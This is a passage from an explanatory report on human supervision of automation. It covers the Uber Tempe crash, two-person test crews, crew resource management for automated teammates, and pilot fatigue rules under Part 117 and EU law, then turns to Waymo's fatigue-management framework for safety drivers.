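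There is good evidence that such inattention is predictable. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, let Google employees try an early system on motorways in 2012 and 2013. They had two hours of training and knew that cameras were recording them. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues report in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) that every participant had shown clear inattention by the end, and some had fallen asleep at the wheel.

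The objection is weaker for phone use. It is hard to keep your mind from wandering after an hour of empty road, but the driver chose to stream a television show although she knew that Uber prohibited phone use. (Green reports that she later said she was using a messaging app for work.) The NTSB described her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency. These descriptions are compatible, because months of uneventful laps can make watching a show feel safe.

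Green also faults the car for not giving the timely takeover request that a Level 3 car should. But Uber employed the driver to act without one. Its rules required drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake at all times.

His question is still more useful than the verdict for preventing another crash, because replacing the driver would have given someone else the same dull task. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber's managers had also become complacent and had stopped using a second crew member because testing was going so well.

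### Would a second person have prevented it?

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, the person behind the wheel was called the "pilot", the passenger the "co-pilot" and their supervisors "flight managers", all terms taken from aviation. The pilot watched the car's driving and took over when necessary. The co-pilot pointed out abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped to navigate, talked to the base and recorded unusual events on a laptop.

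Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that made events easier to record. It told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles. The Tempe driver, whom Uber had hired in June, began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining driver more to do and removed a safeguard, but not that a second person would have prevented this crash.

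A last-moment warning would have had only a small chance of preventing the collision. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, which is when an attentive driver would normally have seen the pedestrian. To stop in time, the driver had to be braking at full force within 1.9 seconds. In that time a passenger would have had to see the pedestrian and shout, and the driver would have had to look up, understand and brake. A passenger typing on a laptop might have seen nothing. A late warning could still have reduced the impact speed.

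The passenger would have had a much better chance earlier in the trip. The car was on public roads for 39 minutes, and a colleague in the next seat would almost certainly have noticed the driver watching a television show. The colleague might have objected, or the driver might not have started watching with someone else in the car. The NTSB similarly described the second person as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

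However, colleagues do not always object. Uber encouraged its drivers to report one another's violations, and nobody reported this driver, though that may only mean that she behaved well while she worked in a pair. The 18 cases in which Uber caught drivers using phones are also inconclusive, because the checks covered months with two-person crews and months with one-person crews, and the NTSB does not separate them. A second person would probably have made the crash less likely, mainly because the driver would have found it harder to watch the show.

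Uber returned to two-person crews when it resumed testing in December 2018. It had the passenger also monitor the road and the driving system, and it trained the two in how to communicate, which is the closest it came to CRM. It also limited testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Because Uber made all these changes at once, the results could not show how much the second person contributed.

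### What Waymo learned from pairs

Favaro and colleagues report that adding a second autonomous specialist, Waymo's term for a safety driver, did not sufficiently protect against fatigue without other measures. They identify four problems but give no figures. Their evidence comes from the company's early investigations and listening sessions with specialists. Waymo also has a financial interest in the conclusion, since a one-person crew costs less. Even so, the problems are plausible, and CRM helps with some more than others.

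The second specialist sits to one side, facing forward, without a clear view of the driver's face, and CRM training can't change that. Signs of tiredness can also be subtle, and other tasks may keep the specialist from noticing them. Pilots sit side by side too, but the pilot monitoring mostly checks the instruments, the flight path and the other pilot's actions, which are easier to see than drowsiness. The second specialist could do something similar by watching the road and the car's planned path, but a camera is better placed to watch the driver's face.

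**Social pressure.** Waymo's specialists took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague and were reluctant to report someone they felt close to. They also timed their extra breaks to suit the other person's needs. CRM should help most here, because it teaches people to raise a concern early and gives them words for it. But airlines developed it largely for junior pilots who deferred to captains, while Waymo's specialists were peers protecting each other. Assertiveness training might help less with loyalty to a peer than with deference to rank. Specialists also need to trust that reporting tiredness will lead to a break and not to punishment, which depends on the employer.

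**Diffused responsibility.** Specialists tended to assume everything was fine until the other person said otherwise, and felt less responsible for noticing their own tiredness. A CRM briefing can assign a task that nobody might otherwise do. For example, it could have assigned someone to watch the altitude while the Eastern Airlines crew near Miami worked on their landing-gear light. In a test car, it could make one person responsible for the road and the other for the car's planned path. It can also remind both of them that they must judge their own tiredness, but they may forget the reminder over a long shift.

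The passenger gets tired too, especially when their only task is to watch the driver. CRM offers little help with this, because even a well-trained crew can become less vigilant, and two people who have been on the same dull route for hours may become inattentive together. Breaks and changes of task are more promising.

One CRM routine might give both people more to do. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a 2018 NASA paper by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes a technique called verbalise, verify, monitor. One pilot states an intended action, the other confirms it, and both watch the result. Pilots use it when changing automation settings and when taxiing at an unfamiliar airport.

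In a test car, the driver might say that the car should slow for a bus ahead, the passenger would agree or disagree, and both would watch what it did. Having to predict the car's behaviour should keep them more involved than watching silently. But after several hours the calls could become a habit, like the "green light" answer at Dallas.

The NTSB and Waymo may view second crew members differently because they were trying to prevent different problems. The problem at Tempe was a visible and deliberate distraction, while Favaro and colleagues were mostly concerned with lapses that people do not choose and may not notice. A colleague in the next seat can see a phone more easily than drowsiness, so two-person crews probably protect better against distraction than against fatigue.

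Waymo's framework still recommends that new specialists begin with a partner and work alone only after an assessment, and only with certain software releases. Anyone with frequent or severe bouts of fatigue should be assessed again before working alone. Favaro and colleagues also warn against assuming that drivers need less specialised training as a prototype matures, since a better system leaves them with less to do. Uber's decision in 2017 to cut the crew as the technology improved ran against that warning, because complacency was becoming more likely.

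### The driving system as a crew member

When a safety driver works alone, the driving system does the job of the pilot flying and the driver does the job of the pilot monitoring. Shively and colleagues propose designing and training for this relationship with CRM in mind. They start from human-autonomy teaming, the idea that people and automation should work together as a good human team does, by sharing ideas, covering for each other and saying what they are doing.

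The proposal depends on two features, the first of which is two-way communication between the pilot and the computer. If a passenger falls ill, for example, the pilot may have information about the hospitals near each airport that the computer lacks, and needs a way to enter it. The computer should show how confident it is in its advice and what the advice is based on, so that the pilot can judge how much to trust it.

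The other feature is the working agreement, which sets out in advance who does what and when the arrangement changes. For example, the automation might be allowed to follow a route by itself until it detects a possible hazard, and then have to check with the pilot before continuing. The agreement resembles an airline's standard procedures, which let two pilots who have never met know what to expect from each other.

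Shively and colleagues then work through the main CRM skills:

- **Briefing:** the crew tells the automation about the weather, alternate airports and any concerns, and agrees who will do what.
- **Backup:** the automation takes on more work when the pilot is overloaded. The notice that it has done so could itself be a distraction, so the pilot might start the change by voice or with a button.
- **Mutual monitoring:** the automation checks whether the pilot is keeping up with the flight, perhaps using heart rate and gaze, while the pilot checks the automation. It might take control if the pilot became incapacitated.
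- **Decision-making:** the automation assesses the pilot's suggestions, explains its own and compares the options.
- **Assertiveness:** a working agreement sets out when the automation must speak up about a problem or offer an alternative.

In 2018, automation typically could not do any of the three things that the proposal requires for decision-making. Language models can now do them, at least in conversation, so the proposal is less speculative. But a convincing explanation of how the system reached its answer can be wrong, and a pilot with little time may be unable to tell.

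The Tempe crash shows why assertiveness is hard to design. Uber's system tracked an object near the car's path for more than four seconds and kept reclassifying it, but did not alert the driver. A working agreement could have required an alert whenever the system could not classify an object consistently. That rule would also have produced false alarms, perhaps many, and people learn to ignore a system that keeps raising them.

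A first officer may not speak up out of deference to the captain, whereas automation may not warn the driver because its designers set a high threshold for warnings. Uber had delayed emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. Training the driver to listen does not solve the problem of missing warnings. Shively and colleagues ask how a machine could give an inattentive person the equivalent of a "touch on the shoulder", and call for more research on getting people to listen.

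*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey by Taylor and Cotter in which most pilots agreed that automation should follow the rules of crew resource management. Their support is a reason to take the idea seriously, but it does not show that such automation would make flying safer.

### A co-pilot that waits for an answer

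Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a software co-pilot for urban air mobility (short flights within a city). They ran it in a flight simulator with a model of the AW609, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. In line with CRM practice, the co-pilot waits for the pilot to acknowledge any information it passes on and leaves the final decision to the pilot.

In one scenario, tall buildings make GPS unreliable. The software detects that the GPS position disagrees with readings from both a laser sensor and a motion sensor. It reports this to the pilot, who can accept or reject the conclusion. The aircraft is designed to switch to another sensor only if the pilot agrees that the current one is unreliable and a reliable alternative exists.

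In the other scenario, the pilot is the first to notice a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and aborts the landing. The software reminds the pilot about the faulty GPS, works out routes to other landing sites and recommends one, with reasons. The pilot can accept the recommendation or ask for alternatives.

The researchers also used formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a model of a system always has a given property. They proved, for example, that in their model of the pilot and software together, the sensor in use never changes when the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. Overall, they found nine errors in the design, the requirements and the translation between models. In two, the software missed the pilot's response, and in another it recommended a new sensor without first checking that the sensor was reliable. One benefit of turning CRM rules into precise requirements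 is that such mistakes can be found before anyone flies with the system.

However, the proofs assume that the pilot responds to every warning about a sensor. The researchers left late responses, and pilots who are too busy to respond, to future work. Those cases matter most for a safety driver, because at Tempe the person the system relied on was not watching.

An automated system can wait for a human to choose between sensors if the aircraft can safely keep flying in the meantime. Uber's system paused for one second before braking, partly to wait for the human, and the pause used up most of the time left. A working agreement for a car therefore has to specify what the machine will do if nobody responds. For a hazard about a second away, the sensible default is to brake, as Uber's system did after the company changed it.

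Leaving the final decision to the pilot also means there is no protection when the pilot is wrong. A pilot who wrongly rejects the GPS warning will keep navigating with a bad sensor, and the software, by design, will not interfere. This is reasonable as long as the pilot is usually the better judge.

### Is it a teammate?

Shively and colleagues argue that automation has advanced far enough to be treated as a teammate. Even someone who likes most of their design ideas has good reasons to resist that word.

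A second pilot is valuable partly as a separate check. In a supervised car, the driving system cannot provide that check because it is what needs checking. If it mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle travelling along the next lane, it will pass that mistake on to the driver, however well it communicates. Volvo's emergency braking had its own sensors and software, so it could act as a separate check without a briefing or working agreement. According to Volvo's simulations, it would probably have saved the pedestrian's life.

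The word could also encourage the complacency that CRM is meant to prevent. Waymo's specialists became less careful about their own tiredness when they had a colleague to rely on. Someone who thinks of the car as a colleague may do the same, with less justification. Automation detects only what its sensors and software can pick up, whereas a human partner might notice that something feels wrong without being able to say what.

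Teammates also share an understanding of the situation, which is difficult to achieve with a machine. Shively and colleagues acknowledge that people and automation start with different information. The automation receives more sensor data than a person could process, while the person is better at understanding what other people want. Two pilots have had similar training and look out of the same windows, so each has a fair idea of what the other may have missed. A safety driver had no such insight into Uber's software, which discarded an object's history whenever it reclassified the object.

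Responsibility is not shared either. Under the NASA proposal, the pilot remains the leader and is ultimately responsible for how the team performs. In its Tempe investigation, the NTSB found serious faults in the system's design and in Uber's management, yet still named the driver as the probable cause. Calling the system a teammate suggests that it shares this responsibility, which in practice stays with the human.

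Defenders of the term argue that it sets a demanding standard for designers, because it leads them to ask whether a pilot can question the automation, whether the automation explains its actions, and whether the pilot and the automation can each track who is doing what. These are good requirements, and engineers can adopt them without using the term.

### Flying with one pilot

Proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots are a stricter test, because their supporters have to show that automation can do what the second pilot does. There is some precedent for smaller crews. Shively and colleagues note that computers made the navigator unnecessary, and that computers and more reliable aircraft did the same for the flight engineer. But both changes left two pilots to check each other.

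Manufacturers including Airbus have explored two further steps. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly alone for the whole flight. The first is the more modest proposal, since both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing and a second pilot would always be on board.

EASA commissioned research on both ideas and published the conclusions in 2025. The research found too little evidence that extended minimum-crew operations, with current cockpit designs, could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. A pilot flying alone could fall ill or doze off unnoticed, and would have nobody to catch errors. Toilet breaks would also be a problem. A resting pilot woken for an emergency might be slow and confused for some time. Single-pilot airliners, the more ambitious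 proposal, are therefore further off.

EASA then focused on how more advanced cockpits could support two pilots. In 2026, airlines in Europe and the United States still fly with at least two pilots, and FAA rules still require this of US airlines.

EASA concluded that flying with one pilot has not been shown to be safe enough, which leaves open whether it could be. Better automation could change that conclusion, particularly if it could detect an incapacitated pilot and land the aircraft. The comparison with cars is also imperfect, because a finished Level 4 car that stops reliably may need nobody on board.

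A test car differs from an airliner because its ability to recognise danger and stop is part of what is being tested. Airliners have mature automation and highly trained pilots, and cruise is usually the quietest part of the flight. Even so, the regulator wanted evidence before it would let one of the two pilots leave the controls. Uber removed the second person from an experimental car after a tablet made it easier to record events, and the NTSB later found the company's risk assessment procedures inadequate.

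## How do airlines limit fatigue, and what do duty limits leave out?

Airlines limit fatigue by keeping within legal limits on working hours and through fatigue risk management, which uses reports and measurements to find out how tired crews are. Both approaches deal mainly with lost sleep and the body clock, and do much less about the monotony of watching a system that rarely fails.

### Two kinds of fatigue

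Sleep-related fatigue comes from lost sleep, a long time awake or the body clock, and sleep relieves it. Task-related fatigue comes from the work itself, including work with too little to do, and a break or a change of task may be enough to relieve it. The two often occur together because a tired person finds it harder to stay alert during dull work.

The simplest way to measure fatigue is to ask people how sleepy they feel. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, they rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), and researchers commonly treat 7 or more as a sign of risk. Reaction-time tests depend less on how well people judge their own sleepiness. In the psychomotor vigilance test, signals appear at irregular intervals over several minutes, the person presses a button as soon as each one appears, and researchers count the slow responses. Electrodes can detect the slower brain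 waves and rolling eye movements of someone drifting towards sleep, and a camera can measure how long the eyelids stay closed.

None of these measures identifies the cause by itself. Researchers also need to know how long the person slept (from a diary or a wrist monitor) and when performance began to fall. If a pilot slept for eight hours, did well at the start of a shift and slowed down after an hour of quiet cruising, the task is a more likely cause than lack of sleep.

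### The accidents and research behind the US rule

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. The NTSB recommended action on pilot fatigue, though it did not name fatigue as a cause of the crash. In August 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to write new limits. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) explains the resulting rules, Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations, which took effect in January 2014.

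An earlier crash is a better argument for the rule. In October 2004, a Corporate Airlines flight hit trees on its approach to Kirksville, Missouri, killing 13 of the 15 people aboard. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably affected the pilots' performance and decisions. They had slept too little overnight, reported early and flown several legs in a long, demanding day. The Board asked for limits that accounted for start times and workload as well as hours.

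The old rules effectively let pilots work for up to 16 hours, whatever the time of day. Airlines regularly shortened the nine-hour rest period, and pilots spent part of it travelling to and from hotels.

The FAA relied on fairly simple sleep research. Most people need about eight hours of sleep and find it harder to sleep during the day. Fatigue is most likely between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m., and it grows with time awake and time on task. The FAA's limit on night work also drew on computer modelling, which predicted that performance would deteriorate substantially after three nights in a row but could be sustained for five if pilots had a two-hour chance to sleep during each night's duty. The rule allows three consecutive nights, or five if pilots get such a break each night.

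### What Part 117 allows

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2022) sets four main limits for a two-pilot crew:

- **Flight time:** nine hours if the pilots report between 05:00 and 19:59, and eight at other times.
- **Flight duty period:** 9 to 14 hours from reporting for work to parking the aircraft after the last flight, depending on the start time and the number of flights.
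- **Rest:** ten hours before each duty, including eight uninterrupted hours in which to sleep. Pilots must also have had 30 consecutive hours off in the previous week.
- **Cumulative caps:** 60 hours of flight duty in any week and 190 in any 28 days, with no more than 100 hours of flying in 28 days and 1,000 in a year.

If something unforeseen happens before take-off, the captain and the airline can extend the duty period by up to two hours. Larger crews can work longer because they take turns sleeping, and four pilots with proper bunks can be on duty for up to 19 hours.

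The example below is an invented week for a pilot who had the previous weekend off, is used to local time and never flies for more than eight hours a day. The US limits come from the eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, the government's online text as it stood in June 2026. The European limits come from the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 83/2014* (2014).

| Day | Reports | Flights | Finishes | Hours on duty | US limit | European basic limit |
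|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 06:00 | 2 | 18:30 | 12.5 | 13 | 13 |
| Tuesday | 07:00 | 4 | 19:30 | 12.5 | 13 | 12 |
| Wednesday | 07:00 | 4 | 19:00 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Thursday | 12:00 | 3 | 23:00 | 11 | 13 | 12.5 |
| Friday | 17:00 | 2 | 04:00 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

The week is legal in the United States because every duty is within its limit, every rest period is longer than ten hours, and the total of 59 hours is one hour below the maximum.

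Under European rules, Tuesday's duty is half an hour too long unless the airline plans an extension and gives the pilot extra rest. The 11.5 hours off before Wednesday are also too few, because pilots must rest for at least as long as their previous duty lasted.

Some European limits are looser than the American ones. A pilot who reports at 1 a.m. for a single flight can be on duty for 11 hours in Europe but nine in the United States, though the European airline must then take extra steps to manage fatigue on that duty.

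Friday is the main concern because a pilot who wakes at 08:00 and does not nap makes the last landing after nearly 20 hours awake, at about the worst time for the body clock. The law requires pilots to arrive rested, but an airline that gives them time to sleep on Friday afternoon cannot ensure that they fall asleep.

### Fatigue risk management

Fatigue risk management is meant to catch problems like this one. An airline predicts which duties will be tiring, checks the predictions against what crews experience and changes the roster where necessary.

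The predictions often come from biomathematical models. A typical model estimates when a pilot on a given roster will sleep, then adds two effects together to predict alertness at each point in the duty. The pressure to sleep builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep, and the body clock adds a daily rhythm with its low point in the early morning. Some models also include the grogginess that follows waking.

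A much simpler tool, the Prior Sleep Wake Model, leaves out the body clock, and a pilot can work it out on paper. EASA's *CS FTL.1.205 Flight duty period (FDP)* (2023) gives the scoring:

1. Count sleep in the 24 hours before duty. Five hours or more scores zero, and each missing hour adds four points.
2. Count sleep in the previous 48 hours. Twelve hours or more scores zero, and each missing hour adds two points.
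3. Work out how long the pilot will have been awake by the end of the duty. Each hour by which this exceeds the 48-hour sleep total adds one point.

Suppose the pilot in the example slept for eight hours on Wednesday night and seven on Thursday night. The first two steps score zero. By 04:00 the pilot will have been awake for 20 hours, five more than the 15 hours slept over those two nights, so the score is five. That is a moderate risk, which calls for a report to a manager and measures such as a nap or closer monitoring by colleagues. At a score of nine or more, the pilot should not even drive to work.

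If the same pilot naps from 14:00 to 16:00 on Friday, the score falls to zero. The nap would help, but "acceptable" seems too favorable a rating for a landing at 04:00. EASA warns that the model ignores the body clock, workload and sleep quality, and tells airlines not to rely on it alone.

Airlines also collect crews' fatigue reports, sleep diaries and survey answers. If pilots keep reporting exhaustion on one route, the airline can look at when they sleep, change the departure time or add a pilot. European airlines must manage night duties and late finishes in this way even when those duties are within the limits.

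A full fatigue risk management system can also let an airline exceed the limits. An airline that wants a 13-hour duty where the US table allows 12 might use a model to compare the two, run a trial in which pilots wear wrist monitors and take reaction-time tests, and add rest before the flight. The FAA may approve the change only if the system protects against fatigue-related accidents at least as well as the limits do. In Europe, the airline must make a similar case and then report within two years on how the change has affected its crews.

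This is more sensible than treating every 12-hour duty as equally tiring. But the airline that benefits from the longer duty also collects the evidence for it, so the approach depends heavily on how closely the regulator examines that evidence. The NTSB has said that such systems should complement fixed limits, not replace them.

### Napping in the cockpit

Pilots sometimes get tired in the air despite these measures. In *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX*, Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues (1994) tested a planned nap on regular trans-Pacific flights. The flights lasted about 7 to 9.5 hours and had three-person Boeing 747 crews with no relief pilots. Twelve crew members took turns resting in their seats for 40 minutes during the cruise. Nine others kept working during a 40-minute control period.

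Crew members who were allowed to rest fell asleep on 93% of the opportunities. On average, they fell asleep in 5.6 minutes and slept for about 26 minutes. In the last 90 minutes of flight, brain and eye recordings showed 120 brief episodes of sleepiness among the nine crew members who had not rested and 34 among the twelve who had. In the final half hour, which included the descent and landing, the group that had not rested had 22 episodes and the rested group had none.

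The experiment was small and the participants were volunteers, but the difference was large and came from physical recordings on real flights. The nap made the crews more alert for the landing, but it did not make up for the sleep they had already lost.

In 1991 the FAA set up a working group on cockpit rest, led by Curtis Graeber, one of the experimenters. The group drafted guidance, but the agency did not put it into effect. Europe permits the practice and calls it controlled rest. A pilot who becomes unexpectedly tired may rest for up to 45 minutes, including about 30 minutes of sleep, if the workload allows. Before taking control, the pilot needs 20 minutes to wake up fully and a briefing from the other pilot.

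In *Effectiveness of the Current Flight and Duty Time Limitations*, Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen (2025) found that 38% of the European pilots they studied had used controlled rest during the measurement period. Of the naps with a reported length, a quarter lasted longer than 30 minutes. In almost 30% of cases, pilots used the rest to head off expected fatigue, although under the rules it is meant for unexpected fatigue.

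The NASA flights had three-person crews, so two people stayed awake while one napped. When one pilot naps in a modern two-person cockpit, only the other is awake, which briefly recreates the single-pilot flying that EASA declined to approve. European guidance does not cover what the crew should do if an emergency begins while one pilot is asleep or still waking up.

### Have the limits worked?

The best recent evidence comes from a two-part study of EASA's rules that the agency itself commissioned. The first part found that high fatigue was more likely on night duties and late finishes, and EASA concluded that duty limits alone could not prevent it on night flights. The agency then widened its requirement for extra fatigue management to cover all such duties.

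In the second part, crews rated their sleepiness at the start of the last descent, just before the busiest part of the flight. Roelen and colleagues found that high fatigue was more likely on all of the several demanding types of duty they studied than on ordinary daytime duties. Longer duties and extra flights each raised the risk. The risk was highest on overnight duties of more than 11 hours by crews whose body clocks were between time zones. Their estimated chance of a rating of 7 or more was close to 70%, though this estimate rests on few observations.

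The study supports the basic design of the rules, which give pilots shorter duties at bad times of day and when they fly more sectors. *Study of EU flight-duty time limits and rest requirements* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which took part, goes further and calls the limits largely effective. That is hard to reconcile with the overnight figure, unless "largely" allows for a big exception. Roelen and colleagues doubted that cutting hours further would help much, because so many factors interact. How long a pilot had slept in the previous 24 hours was a strong and consistent predictor of fatigue, and a duty limit affects that only indirectly. *Effectiveness of flight time limitations for aircrew members*, from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, which also took part, recommends extending the extra fatigue management to every duty of ten hours or more.

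The study compared different duties under the current limits, not crews before and after the limits took effect, so its results don't show how much the limits reduced fatigue.

### Cargo crews and silent crews

Part 117 does not apply to cargo flights unless the airline opts in. Cargo airlines routinely fly at night, so the rule leaves out many of the crews who most need protection from the effects of the body clock.

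The FAA exempted cargo airlines because it estimated that compliance would cost them $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo crash would be worth between $20 million and $33 million, since few people are aboard. Cargo airlines added that their pilots fly fewer hours and can often sleep while ground staff sort the freight. The NTSB, however, had supported a single standard because human fatigue works the same way in every kind of operation. The economic argument may justify accepting more risk, but it is not evidence that cargo pilots are less tired. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.1* still covered only passenger operations in December 2025.

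For the pilots it covers, the rule depends heavily on their willingness to admit that they are tired. US pilots must declare themselves fit before each flight, and an airline may not let a pilot continue flying after they report being too fatigued. The FAA also proposed that airlines assess their pilots independently, but dropped the idea.

Critics say that crews often keep quiet about being tired. A pilot may worry about pay, a manager's reaction or stranding passengers, and a very tired pilot may not realise how impaired they are. European rules require a non-punitive process when a captain uses their discretion to extend a duty or shorten a rest. That should help, but pilots may not trust the process.

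Fatigue risk management is also weaker when pilots do not report fatigue, because an airline that receives few reports cannot tell whether its crews are rested or afraid to report. The European nap figures suggest that some pilots set off knowing they will get tired and plan to cope in the air. That is not necessarily reckless on a long night flight, but an airline would want to know about it.

### A rested pilot can still stop noticing

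Part 117 defines fatigue as the result of "lack of sleep or increased physical activity". This definition leaves out tiredness from sitting still and watching. The FAA's explanation of the rule lists time on task among the causes of fatigue, but the limits address it only by capping the hours. Vigilance can decline within about half an hour, with more than eight hours left in even the shortest maximum duty period.

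The duty table can even be misleading about fatigue from monitoring. A pilot who reports at 08:00 may be on duty for up to 14 hours with one flight but only 11.5 with seven. This makes sense for airlines, because take-offs and landings are demanding and the European study confirmed that extra flights make crews more tired. But one long flight also involves the most uninterrupted monitoring, and the table allows the longest duty for it.

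The evidence on duty limits covers sleepiness better than lapses in attention. A sleepiness rating taken at the top of descent, when the work is picking up, may miss a lapse three hours earlier over the ocean. A pilot can also feel wide awake while thinking about something else, and a sleepiness scale would not detect that.

Airline crews have other defences against monotony. The two pilots can talk to each other, and they have radio calls to answer and fuel checks to make. A pilot whose attention lapses briefly during a quiet cruise also usually has time to recover. Part 117 sets no limit on how long a two-pilot crew may watch the instruments without a break.

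## How is fatigue managed in people who watch automated vehicles?

Lost sleep and monotony can both tire safety drivers, and Waymo has developed a programme to counter this fatigue with cameras, questions from the car and extra breaks. Experiments give some support to parts of the programme, but only over periods of less than an hour, and Waymo's published account does not include a test of the whole programme. In California, people who test automated trucks must follow the limits on truck drivers' hours, but the testing rules set no such limit for people who test automated cars.

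### Google's motorway trial

In 2012 and 2013, Google lent employees a system that drove within its lane on motorways but that the driver had to watch constantly. None of the employees had helped to develop it, and they received only two hours of training. Test footage showed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph, according to *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Arab News, 2017).

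Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes and 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes. The effect appeared within two weeks of continued use.

A longer session gives a driver more time to do something careless, so part of this difference would appear even if people stayed equally careful. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes and the risk per minute never changed, the long sessions would have to average about an hour and a half to reach 66%. That is a long drive around Silicon Valley, so people probably did become less careful as they went on. But Favaro and colleagues do not say how many people took part or how long the sessions lasted, so the figures are only a rough guide.

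John Krafcik, who became chief executive in 2015, told reporters that the company decided a couple of days after the napping incident to give up on systems that relied on a driver to take over. CleanTechnica quotes him as saying that drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". Improving the system would probably have made drivers trust it more and watch it less. The company therefore concentrated on Level 4 cars, which need no human fallback.

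This decision solved the problem for future passengers, but Waymo's test specialists still had to supervise automated vehicles for a whole shift. Google's employees had done this badly for half an hour.

### Waymo's programme

Waymo published a fatigue risk management framework in 2022 with twenty countermeasures under five headings. Much of the framework consists of recommendations to Waymo's transport contractors, because they employ the specialists.

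| Heading | What it includes | Closest airline practice |
|---|---|---|
| Continued education | Lessons on sleep and the signs of fatigue, retraining, and feedback from specialists | Fatigue training for crews |
| Awareness and reporting | Sleepiness surveys and several ways to raise a concern | Fatigue reports and sleepiness ratings |
| Real-time vigilance assessment | A camera that tracks the eyes and head, and remote staff who rate drowsiness on video | The other pilot, who may notice drowsiness |
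| Supplemental engagement | Questions from the car, and a second alert if the specialist may not have noticed a switch to manual driving | Radio calls and fuel checks, which also break up the monotony |
| Adaptive scheduling | Gradual changes of start time, extra breaks and off-road work for tired staff | Rosters that allow for sleep, and relief pilots on long flights |

The example below is invented, but each step comes from the framework. A specialist who works alone starts at 10:00 on Monday, 12:00 on Tuesday and 14:00 on Wednesday. Employers should move start times later rather than earlier, because people tend to sleep better that way.

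Before setting off, the driver rates how sleepy she has felt over the past five minutes as 3 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. In the city she has plenty to do, and she comments aloud on how the car handles junctions and parked vans. Later the roads empty and she goes quiet. After enough time or distance without any input from her, the car prompts her with a question about the driving conditions, which she answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The timing varies so that she can't predict it, and she may ignore any question if she needs to focus on the road.

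An hour later she misses a question and its follow-up, so support staff contact her. Soon afterwards the camera detects that her eyelids are closing for longer. The monitoring system sounds a tone, vibrates her seat, flashes a light and sends the video to several remote raters, who independently rate her drowsiness on a five-level scale. Closing the eyes for two seconds or more is a sign of the fourth level, and at 40 mph the car would travel about 36 metres in two seconds. The raters also do routine checks and cannot tell which videos the camera has flagged, so the alarm does not bias them.

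They judge her moderately drowsy because she is rubbing her face and shifting in her seat. Her supervisor suggests a break with some exercise or conversation. She then rates herself 6, "some signs of sleepiness", one point below the usual sign of risk. At this level, the framework suggests a further break and another survey. The break does not help, so the supervisor gives her off-road work and another specialist takes the car. In a more serious case, the supervisor could have sent someone to collect both her and the car.

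A specialist's survey answers do not count towards her formal drowsiness rating, because counting them would give people a reason to exaggerate their alertness. That rating comes from the camera and the raters, and an employer may suspend a specialist whose fatigue keeps recurring. Knowing this, a specialist may still hesitate to report a 6, much as pilots hesitate to report fatigue.

The second alert addresses a different danger, in which a specialist switches the car to manual driving without noticing. This could happen if she taps the accelerator by accident when the car hits a pothole. If she is tired, she could miss the first alert and keep supervising a car that nobody is driving. The crew near Miami in 1972 made a similar mistake when they failed to notice that their autopilot had disengaged. If the specialist gives no suitable input after the second alert, the system may notify support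 staff.

### What Waymo added and left out

Favaro and colleagues drew on railways, trucking and the nuclear and chemical industries as well as aviation. Airlines were already familiar with sleepiness ratings, fatigue reports and rosters that allow for sleep. The live monitoring and in-car questions differ more from airline practice. Airlines measure alertness mainly to find out whether a roster is too tiring, whereas Waymo also measures it to decide whether someone should continue driving. This suits road vehicles because a two-second lapse can kill someone and a replacement driver can usually reach a parked car, but an airline cannot send a replacement pilot to a plane in flight.

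The framework sets no maximum shift and no maximum time at the wheel, although such limits are the most familiar way airlines manage fatigue. It recommends ways to arrange shifts and breaks, but an employer could adopt all twenty countermeasures and still schedule very long days.

Favaro and colleagues describe the programme but do not compare crashes, missed hazards or drowsiness with and without it. They say several of the methods need more research, because most existing studies are of tasks other than supervising advanced automation. They recommend using several overlapping measures because no single measure has worked well enough.

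Using several measures is sensible, but more than one can miss the same problem. A specialist who feels alert may honestly choose a 3 on the survey while missing things on the road, and the camera may not help if the specialist's eyes are open and facing the road. The in-car questions could reveal the lapse because they require a response, but answering a question is easier than noticing a hazard without a prompt.

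### Experiments on monotony

Short experiments show that drivers can become sleepier when a car drives itself. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) gave 23 adults three 17-minute rides around a test track in Stuttgart. Participants drove one ride by hand. In the Level 2 ride they had to supervise the car constantly, and in the Level 3 ride they only had to be ready for a takeover request. The order of the rides varied, and no participant had used an automated car before.

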